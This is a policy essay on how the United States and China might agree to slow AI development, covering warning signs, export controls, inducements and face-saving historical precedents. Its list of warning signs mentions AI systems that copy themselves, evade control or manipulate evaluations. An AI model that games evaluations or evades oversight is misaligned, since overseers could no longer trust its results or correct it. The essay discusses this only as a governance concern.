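*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) starts from what both countries fear rather than which of them is ahead. Shlomit Wagman used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in that field. Wagman thinks the two governments won't agree on privacy, censorship or military uses, but neither would benefit from AI systems that copy themselves, evade control or help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

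They would therefore agree in advance on early warning signs:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

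If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work before reaching it. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that both sides prefer to comply.

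This design could ease the problem of second place, because the leader would usually reach a warning sign first and have to slow down while the follower narrowed the gap. That makes the pact more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States. Several of the warning signs have already appeared at American companies, so the pact might require those companies to slow down as soon as it took effect.

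The penalties would be harder to design. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere become warier of doing business with them. This pressure works well against small countries that depend on foreign banks, but the United States and China, both members of the Task Force, are each large enough to resist it. They would have to rely mainly on penalties they could impose on each other.

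### Whether export controls help or harm negotiations

Export controls give the United States bargaining power only if China wants what they withhold, and Chinese companies clearly do. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cloud company executive who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use.

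This power may not last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War, and predicts that controls on China will also weaken over time. It notes that Huawei recovered from American restrictions and is arguably stronger than before. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the controls of October 2022 greatly accelerated China's drive to make its own technology. Anthropic replies that there is little evidence that Chinese chips will soon rival American ones. Both could be right, since the controls could hold China back for several years and still encourage it to build a competing industry. Better algorithms will also reduce the number of chips China needs. If Washington wants to trade the controls for a pacing deal, it should probably do so soon.

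American policy has changed often, which makes both its threats and its promises less believable. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls on chips "should not be up for negotiation". Under President Trump, the administration bargained over them in trade talks. It allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20 chip in 2025 and then, in December, the more powerful H200. Chinese leaders can reasonably conclude that the controls are negotiable, but also that China might get them lifted by buying more American goods instead of slowing its AI development.

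Others would rather keep selling American technology to China, so that China comes to depend on it. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* discusses how dependent China would be willing to become, and whether Washington could use that dependence later. Rhodium Group doubts that the approach fits Beijing's policy of self-reliance.

Controls might also convince China that safety talks are a trap. In September 2026, the state-run Global Times reported that Chinese experts believed American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so were both meant to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans,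 and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

The history of arms control may add to this suspicion. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a conversation in Beijing about how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

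A state newspaper has reason to present American proposals in a bad light, so its articles don't prove what Chinese leaders think. The distrust is mutual. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, supports a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure. It argues that Beijing has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety.

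China joined talks in September 2026 and agreed to an incident channel while controls were in force, so controls don't rule out small agreements that involve no slowdown. Controls would look much less like a trap if Washington said publicly what China could do to have them relaxed.

### What each side could offer

MIRI suggests combining threats with inducements, including a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. The best inducements are valuable to a party that complies but of little use to one that cheats.

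| Inducement | Value to the weaker side | How quickly the other side can withdraw it | Effect on breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the best models | Uses advanced AI without having to build it | Immediately | Small, if the provider can prevent distillation |
| Chip sales | More computing power under its own control | Only future deliveries | Much shorter |
| Rented computing power in monitored data centres | More computing power for permitted uses | Within days | Small |
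| Shared safety research | Safer models at less cost | Never, once published | Small, unless the research also improves capability |
| A guaranteed share of the world's computing power | Protection against falling further behind | As slowly as the agreement allows | Depends on who holds the chips |

Chip sales are the most obvious offer and the most dangerous. When Trump allowed the H200 sales, the former official Rush Doshi warned that exporting American hardware could be "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). If each H200 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 2 million of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a day and a half. The United States could reduce the danger by delivering chips in small batches and stopping deliveries if China cheated, or by requiring that the chips stay in monitored data centres.

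Access to models is safer because the provider can end it at once. For the same reason, it may not satisfy China, which would depend on a rival for technology used throughout its economy. Shared research is easier to accept, and the Center for American Progress wanted it on the agenda for the September dialogue, but it would be a small reward for a large concession.

A guaranteed share would address Salib's point more directly. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made their larger fleets less threatening to Japan. The arrangement held for over a decade, but Japan came to resent the ratio, demanded equality, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.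 An agreement that raised China's share of the world's computing power on a schedule might last longer, because China could reach parity by waiting. But the United States would be giving up an advantage that supporters of export controls consider essential.

The stronger side could also promise not to use its advantage to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries, because a rival might otherwise take extreme preventive action, even if it was wrong about what American AI could do. Delaney is sceptical that any promise would bind a country that had become unbeatable. One possibility is to train American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a model without this restriction. China would need a way to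 verify the restriction, and the United States might not want to limit itself so severely.

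## How competitors can back down without losing face

A government can think restraint is wise and still find it hard to accept because its leader has told the country it must win. On 14 September 2026, President Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). China's government has also publicly dismissed American warnings. If either government later accepted a limit, it would have to explain the change to its people and to its rival.

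### Why retreat is costly even when it is wise

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing away from a public stand. The idea comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models an international crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment, each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does more political damage the longer the public confrontation has lasted. A leader who would suffer badly for bluffing is less likely to be bluffing, so the other side learns what the leader would fight for. But if both leaders commit themselves before either has learned this, they may fight over something that neither thought was worth a war.

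The worked example of a race can include audience costs. Suppose a leader who has promised to win loses A at home by holding back, whatever the rival does. Restraint then pays on average only if

p ≥ (4 − x + A) / 2

where p is the chance that the rival holds back and x is the danger that each racer adds. When x is 3 and A is 0, the leader needs to be 50% sure of the rival. When A is 0.5, the figure is 75%. Once A is more than 1, racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back, so domestic politics has turned an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

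Leaders also worry about their reputation with rivals. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a country's commitments depend on one another, because rivals who see it retreat once expect it to retreat again. Even staying out of a contest can look like a retreat. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Schelling pointed out that "with chicken it takes two not to play", because a driver who publicly declines the challenge has already lost. A government that never promised to win the AI race could likewise look weak if it announced that it wasn't taking part.

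Companies answer to different audiences than governments do. Investors may take a slowdown as a sign that research has stalled, and they can sell their shares within minutes. AI researchers who want to work on the strongest models may leave for a rival. Customers choosing a supplier for several years may prefer a company whose models keep improving. Scholars have measured the political damage from backing down much more carefully than these commercial risks.

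### What survey experiments have found

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) gave 1,127 American adults a story in which one country invades another. The United States stayed out in both versions, but in one the president had said it would, and in the other the president had threatened to push the invader back. Support for the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% said the president had said one thing and done another. The loss of support was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

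In a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, 39% of people approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information, compared with 33% for a president who had never got involved. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the usual penalty for backing down had disappeared. Levy, McKoy and colleagues cited these figures in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) and extended the test to leaders who promise to stay out of a war and then join it. They recruited 2,226 Americans online and divided them into six groups of about 370.

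| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent no troops | 29% | 65% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

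The president's approval was 22 points lower after abandoning a threat and 12 points lower after breaking a promise to stay out of a war. But when the president explained that, according to new intelligence, the change of course served American interests, and that military experts agreed, backing down was 14 points more popular than never having made the threat. The same explanation removed nearly all the penalty for joining a war after promising not to. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Both helped, though the intelligence helped slightly more.

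The reason a leader gives also matters in China. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) report a survey experiment they ran there in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Chinese respondents were more willing to accept a concession if their leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, cited the cost of conflict to China's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. They were less willing if the leader backed down because of American military threats, and nationalists and hawks reacted especially badly. Quek and Johnston conclude that American pressure might make it harder for Chinese leaders to retreat.

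A rival can also make it easier for a leader to back down. Quek's *Untying Hands* (2022) found that a leader's public was more forgiving of a retreat when the other side offered reassurance, appealed to shared norms or made a threat of its own. The finding about threats seems to conflict with the Chinese result. One possible explanation is that a threat can make a retreat look prudent or humiliating, depending on who makes the threat and how the audience feels about them.

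Leaders on both sides may want to claim victory at the same time. Koo and Quek (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, tested this in China during the trade war with the United States. They found that some ways of describing a retreat as a win made it less damaging to the Chinese government. But these claims became less effective when the American government described its own actions in the same way, even if the United States was the one backing down.

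A leader's justifications for backing down may work at home but not abroad. *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Quek, Kohama and Tago, 2024) examined a real dispute between China and Japan and found that the strategies that protected a Japanese leader's standing with the Japanese public generally did nothing to repair the damage to Japan's reputation with outsiders.

### How far to trust the surveys

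Respondents in these surveys read a few sentences about an imaginary crisis, with no party leaders or television commentators telling them what to think. Levy and colleagues' sample was also young, with 86% of respondents under 44, compared with 44% of American adults. A leader can also lose approval without losing an election.

Real crises provide much less evidence of audience costs. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it was consistent. The paper found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to fight. Supporters of the theory can answer that leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the largest costs never appear in the record.

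The political damage from backing down also needs to be compared with the damage from going ahead. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticises Tomz's experiment for omitting this comparison, and measures presidential approval after every possible outcome, including war. A leader who loses 10 points of approval by backing down may still have chosen well if going ahead would have meant losing 20.

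All these survey experiments concern military or trade disputes. The public has less settled views on AI, and investors and employees would lose the most from a slowdown. The surveys are probably more reliable about which explanations help than about how much support a president would lose by backing down. That loss should also be smaller if voters never wanted a race.

### What makes a retreat easier

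A retreat damages a leader when people conclude that the leader gave in, and so will give in again. To prevent this, competitors can make it unclear who gave in by moving at the same time, accepting equal terms or keeping a concession private. They can give another reason for the retreat, such as an outside event or a neutral party's proposal. Or they can start with steps so small that a leader loses little if the rival doesn't respond.

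### Moving at the same time

In May 2025, the United States and China agreed in Geneva to suspend most of their new tariffs for 90 days. According to International Intrigue's *A US-China trade truce*, the American rate fell from 145% to 30% and the Chinese rate from 125% to 10%. Each side cut its rate by 115 percentage points, so the concessions looked equal even though the American rate remained higher.

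Both governments still claimed that the other had been desperate for a deal. In *China and US manage to avoid a lose-lose trade war*, Lo expected nationalists in each country to say that the other had backed down first. Both sides could say this because the two governments had backed down together. But each government could also check the other's tariffs immediately, and both were losing money every day the dispute continued.

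### A reason outside either side's control

Greece and Turkey nearly went to war over two uninhabited islets in 1996. In August 1999, an earthquake near Istanbul killed more than 17,000 people, and Greece sent rescuers. Turkey did the same when an earthquake struck Athens the following month. That December, Greece dropped its opposition to making Turkey a candidate for European Union membership.

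The reconciliation had begun before the earthquakes, with talks between the two foreign ministers earlier that year. But the earthquakes gave both governments a reason to help an old enemy in public without looking weak. The disasters struck both countries, so neither had to be the only one accepting help.

### A neutral proposer

In 1977, an arbitration court awarded Chile three disputed islands near the southern tip of South America. Argentina's military government rejected the ruling and came close to invading in December 1978. The two countries then accepted mediation by Pope John Paul II. The treaty they signed in 1984 also gave Chile the islands but limited its claims to the surrounding sea. About four-fifths of Argentine voters supported the treaty in a referendum. The pope's involvement made the concession easier for a Catholic country to accept, but Argentina had also lost the Falklands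 War and become a democracy by then.

Survey evidence supports this. *To war or not to war* describes a December 2021 survey experiment in Japan about a hypothetical crisis in which the government backs down after China takes control of a disputed island. The government lost less support if it turned to the United Nations for mediation, turned to an international court, or emphasised the threat of war or the likely casualties.

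### Private concessions

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended partly because of a secret trade. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within four to five months if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and kept the promise about Turkey secret. In public, President John F. Kennedy promised only not to invade Cuba, which allowed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to say he had protected an ally. The United States had removed the Jupiters by the end of April 1963.

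Kennedy also had a fallback, which he never needed to use. If Khrushchev had refused, the UN secretary-general might have proposed the same trade in public, so that Kennedy could agree to a UN request instead of a Soviet demand.

Keeping the missile trade secret protected Kennedy much better than Khrushchev, who seemed to have retreated in return for very little. When his colleagues removed him from power two years later, Cuba was among their complaints. The secrecy also led the American public to believe that firmness alone had worked. A generation of politicians drew the same mistaken lesson about how to handle a crisis before Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, publicly confirmed the trade in 1989.

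### Small steps that invite a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation, a way for rivals to reduce tension without first trusting each other. One country announces a small conciliatory step and invites the other to respond, but doesn't make the step conditional on a promise. It then carries out the step on schedule, in a way the rival can check, while keeping enough military strength to be safe if the rival does nothing. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the country does just enough to restore the balance and then tries again.

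On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Negotiators met in Moscow in July and took ten days to agree on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

This sequence fits Osgood's method well, but other things helped. The Cuban crisis had frightened both governments, and their negotiators had been discussing a test ban for years. Kennedy's step also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, and the treaty let both countries continue testing underground.

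The order of the steps seems to matter too. For a working paper, Han surveyed 2,324 people about a hypothetical reconciliation between the United States and China in the South China Sea. Americans supported it less when China's cooperation was erratic or shrank over time than when it was steady or growing. A modest start that both sides can build on may be better than a grand gesture followed by smaller ones.

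### Parity and agreed ratios

At the start of the Washington Naval Conference in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some of them unfinished, and named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. His proposed ratio of 5:5:3 for the American, British and Japanese fleets roughly matched their existing strength, so he could present it as a neutral standard rather than an American demand.

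Japanese naval officers wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The limits on American and British fortifications in the Pacific made this easier to accept, as did permission to keep the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap and Japanese schoolchildren had reportedly helped pay for.

The ratio was easy to understand, which helped its opponents as well as its supporters. Anyone could see that Japan had accepted a smaller number. In 1931 a former American codebreaker, Herbert Yardley, revealed that the United States had read Japan's telegrams during the conference and knew it would settle for 60%. His book sold well in Japan and strengthened the case of officers who already considered the treaty a humiliation. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

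An equal split is easier to defend. *A Preference for War* found that leaders are sometimes most popular when they divide a disputed good 50–50, even if they could have got more. It also found that hostile language from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed, which gives the other leader a political reason to fight.

### A halt that collapsed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons within days of one another in late 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides had reported that a network of monitoring posts could detect most tests. Their report gave the countries a shared technical standard, and the halt was a first step that each country could reverse.

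The halt lasted almost three years. No treaty followed, because new data suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the governments couldn't agree on inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and dozens more over the next two months, including the most powerful in history.

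The Soviet Union had evidently prepared for these tests while the halt was in force. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but didn't begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962. The favourable conditions had helped the three governments to stop testing, but gave them little reason to continue the halt. They had no agreed inspections, no penalty for leaving and no plan for a country outside the arrangement.

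### What these conditions could look like for AI

Nobody has tested these conditions on an agreement to slow AI. The table below draws inferences from other kinds of disputes.

| Condition | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Moving at the same time | Both governments halt training runs above a set size on the same date | A halt in training is much harder to see than a tariff cut |
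| An outside reason | Both respond to an incident that harmed people in both countries | An incident at one country's laboratory embarrasses that country |
| A neutral proposer | A joint group of American and Chinese scientists recommends the limit | Each government may suspect the other's scientists of following orders |
| A private concession | The United States quietly relaxes some chip controls several months later | Chip sales are hard to hide, and Congress might block them |
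| Small steps | Each country halts its largest runs for 30 days, then for longer if both comply | Either can use the halt to prepare for its next run |
| Parity | The same capability ceiling applies to both | The leader reaches the ceiling first and has to wait |

A private concession is probably the weakest option. In 1962, a few officials could keep secret the US promise to remove its missiles from Turkey, and carrying it out took only a few months. An AI agreement would last for years and involve thousands of company employees. If a secret concession came out, opponents in both countries could attack the whole agreement as dishonest.

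An outside reason for backing down looks more promising. The evidence that newer models are harder to monitor applies to every developer, so a government could cite it without admitting that its own companies were careless. This evidence also resembles the new information in the experiments, especially if experts from several countries agree on it.

### How a leader who promised dominance could accept a limit

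Trump has said that the only guardrail the United States needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". If he negotiated a limit on AI himself, he could present it as proof of a strong president and still say that he opposed regulation. According to Forlini, Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, which would give both of them an achievement to claim.

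Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, compares a US-China deal to slow AI with President Nixon's 1972 visit to China. Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it. Trump's record of confronting China might protect him in the same way. The post proposes a cap on each country's new data centre capacity, and predicts that it would be popular because people on both the left and the right oppose more data centres. If so, Trump would be moving towards what voters want, and the historical record suggests that being inconsistent would do him little political harm. The post also acknowledges that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, which could lose him support among investors.

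Trump's promise not to put on the brakes is more like a promise to stay out of a war than a threat to start one. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, breaking that kind of promise did less damage than backing down from a threat, and new information made up for nearly all of it. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a president should announce a limit together with the evidence that made it necessary.

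If Trump said that American pressure had forced China to stop, Xi would find the deal harder to defend. Trump could instead say that it kept American families safe and American companies in business, which wouldn't make China look weak. The two governments could also describe the deal differently. After the September summit, they published separate accounts that used different names for the technology.

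### How China could accept a limit without conceding inferiority

Many people in China distrust American calls for a slowdown, so China would find it easier to announce its own decision on the same day as the United States than to join an American plan. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that "China does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate its AI investments".

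Capping both countries' AI capabilities at the same level would suit China better than slowing both by the same percentage. A shared ceiling would let China catch up, while an equal slowdown would keep it permanently in second place, which Salib and Goldstein expect it to refuse. Japan accepted that kind of position in 1922, when it agreed to a naval limit that would always be lower than America's. The United States would give up the most at first under a shared ceiling, so the ceiling might have to be high enough for American companies to keep selling better products for a while.

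The justifications that Chinese respondents accepted in 2015 would also fit an AI agreement. The Chinese government could say that uncontrolled AI threatens China's development, that restraint suits a peaceful power, or that it was responding to a proposal from the United Nations. China has already called for international governance of AI, so it could describe a limit as something it had wanted all along. American officials would have to resist contradicting this.

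Public threats would make backing down harder. Quek and Johnston studied military threats, and Chinese people might react less strongly to trade restrictions. Even so, if the United States threatened to throttle China's AI industry to get a deal, it would probably do better to make the threat privately and let China present the result as an exchange.

### How a company could slow down without seeming to have failed

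In September 2020, while several rivals were close to finishing their own Covid-19 vaccines, AstraZeneca paused trials of its vaccine because a participant had fallen ill. The company described the pause as routine. People could believe this because companies write stopping rules before a drug trial begins, and independent experts and regulators help decide when it can resume. The British trial restarted within days. The American trial resumed in late October, and AstraZeneca fell further behind Pfizer and Moderna in the United States.

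An AI company could similarly reduce the stigma of a pause by publishing the conditions for stopping before it starts training and letting outside evaluators decide when they are met. Investors would then have less reason to think that a pause meant research had stalled. They could infer even less from a short review scheduled after every large training run, because it would happen whether or not anything had gone wrong. OpenAI's four-week pause in autumn 2026 lacked these features, since the company decided for itself when to stop and resume.

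Each audience also needs its own reason to stay. Customers mainly need to know that existing models will keep working and improving in small ways. Many employees of frontier companies have asked for the ability to slow down, so some might prefer an employer that did. For investors, Continuations argues that businesses are years away from making full use of current models, so a slowdown would let AI companies' revenue catch up while they spent less on data centres. But this works only if competitors slow down too.

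### Whether an easy exit makes commitments less credible

Leaders' threats and promises are less credible if they can always find an excuse to back down. Snyder and Borghard argue that vague threats are easier to abandon, but an opponent who notices the vagueness has less reason to give way. In an AI agreement, a country might doubt that its rival would punish cheating, or that the rival would keep its own promise when that became inconvenient.

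However, negotiators can make it easy to leave a race and hard to leave an agreement. In the worked example, when x is 1, joint restraint is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 4. If a leader would lose more than 1 at home for breaking a public promise of restraint, the leader does better by keeping it, as long as the rival keeps its promise too. The same audience cost that kept the leader in the race before the deal would then help prevent the leader from breaking it.

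The experiments suggest that this protection is weak, because new information can also excuse breaking a promise of restraint. A leader who wanted to leave could claim that intelligence agencies had caught the other side cheating, and voters couldn't check. The 1963 test ban treaty makes such claims harder to invent quickly, because a country that wants to leave must give three months' notice and decide that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. No country has left the treaty. An AI agreement could go further and require a joint body to examine the evidence first, though three months might be too long to wait if AI is improving quickly.

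Schelling thought a negotiator who gives way needs to reinterpret the original commitment in a way that even the opponent finds persuasive. The best excuse for backing down explains one retreat and no others. A leader who stops because of a serious AI incident hasn't shown that the next threat will work, because nobody can produce such an incident on demand. Citing a vague national interest alone is a weaker excuse, since the leader could use it to justify abandoning any other commitment.

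Some threats are also believable whatever a leader's reputation. When x is 3, a side whose rival has started racing gets −5 by racing too and −6 by holding back, so the rival should expect that side to race even if its leader has often backed down. When x is 5, the side gets −9 by racing and −8 by holding back. A rival that thought AI was less dangerous might then cheat, expecting no response. The objection is therefore strongest when AI is most dangerous, because a threat to restart the race is then hardest to believe. The parties would need some other penalty for cheating.
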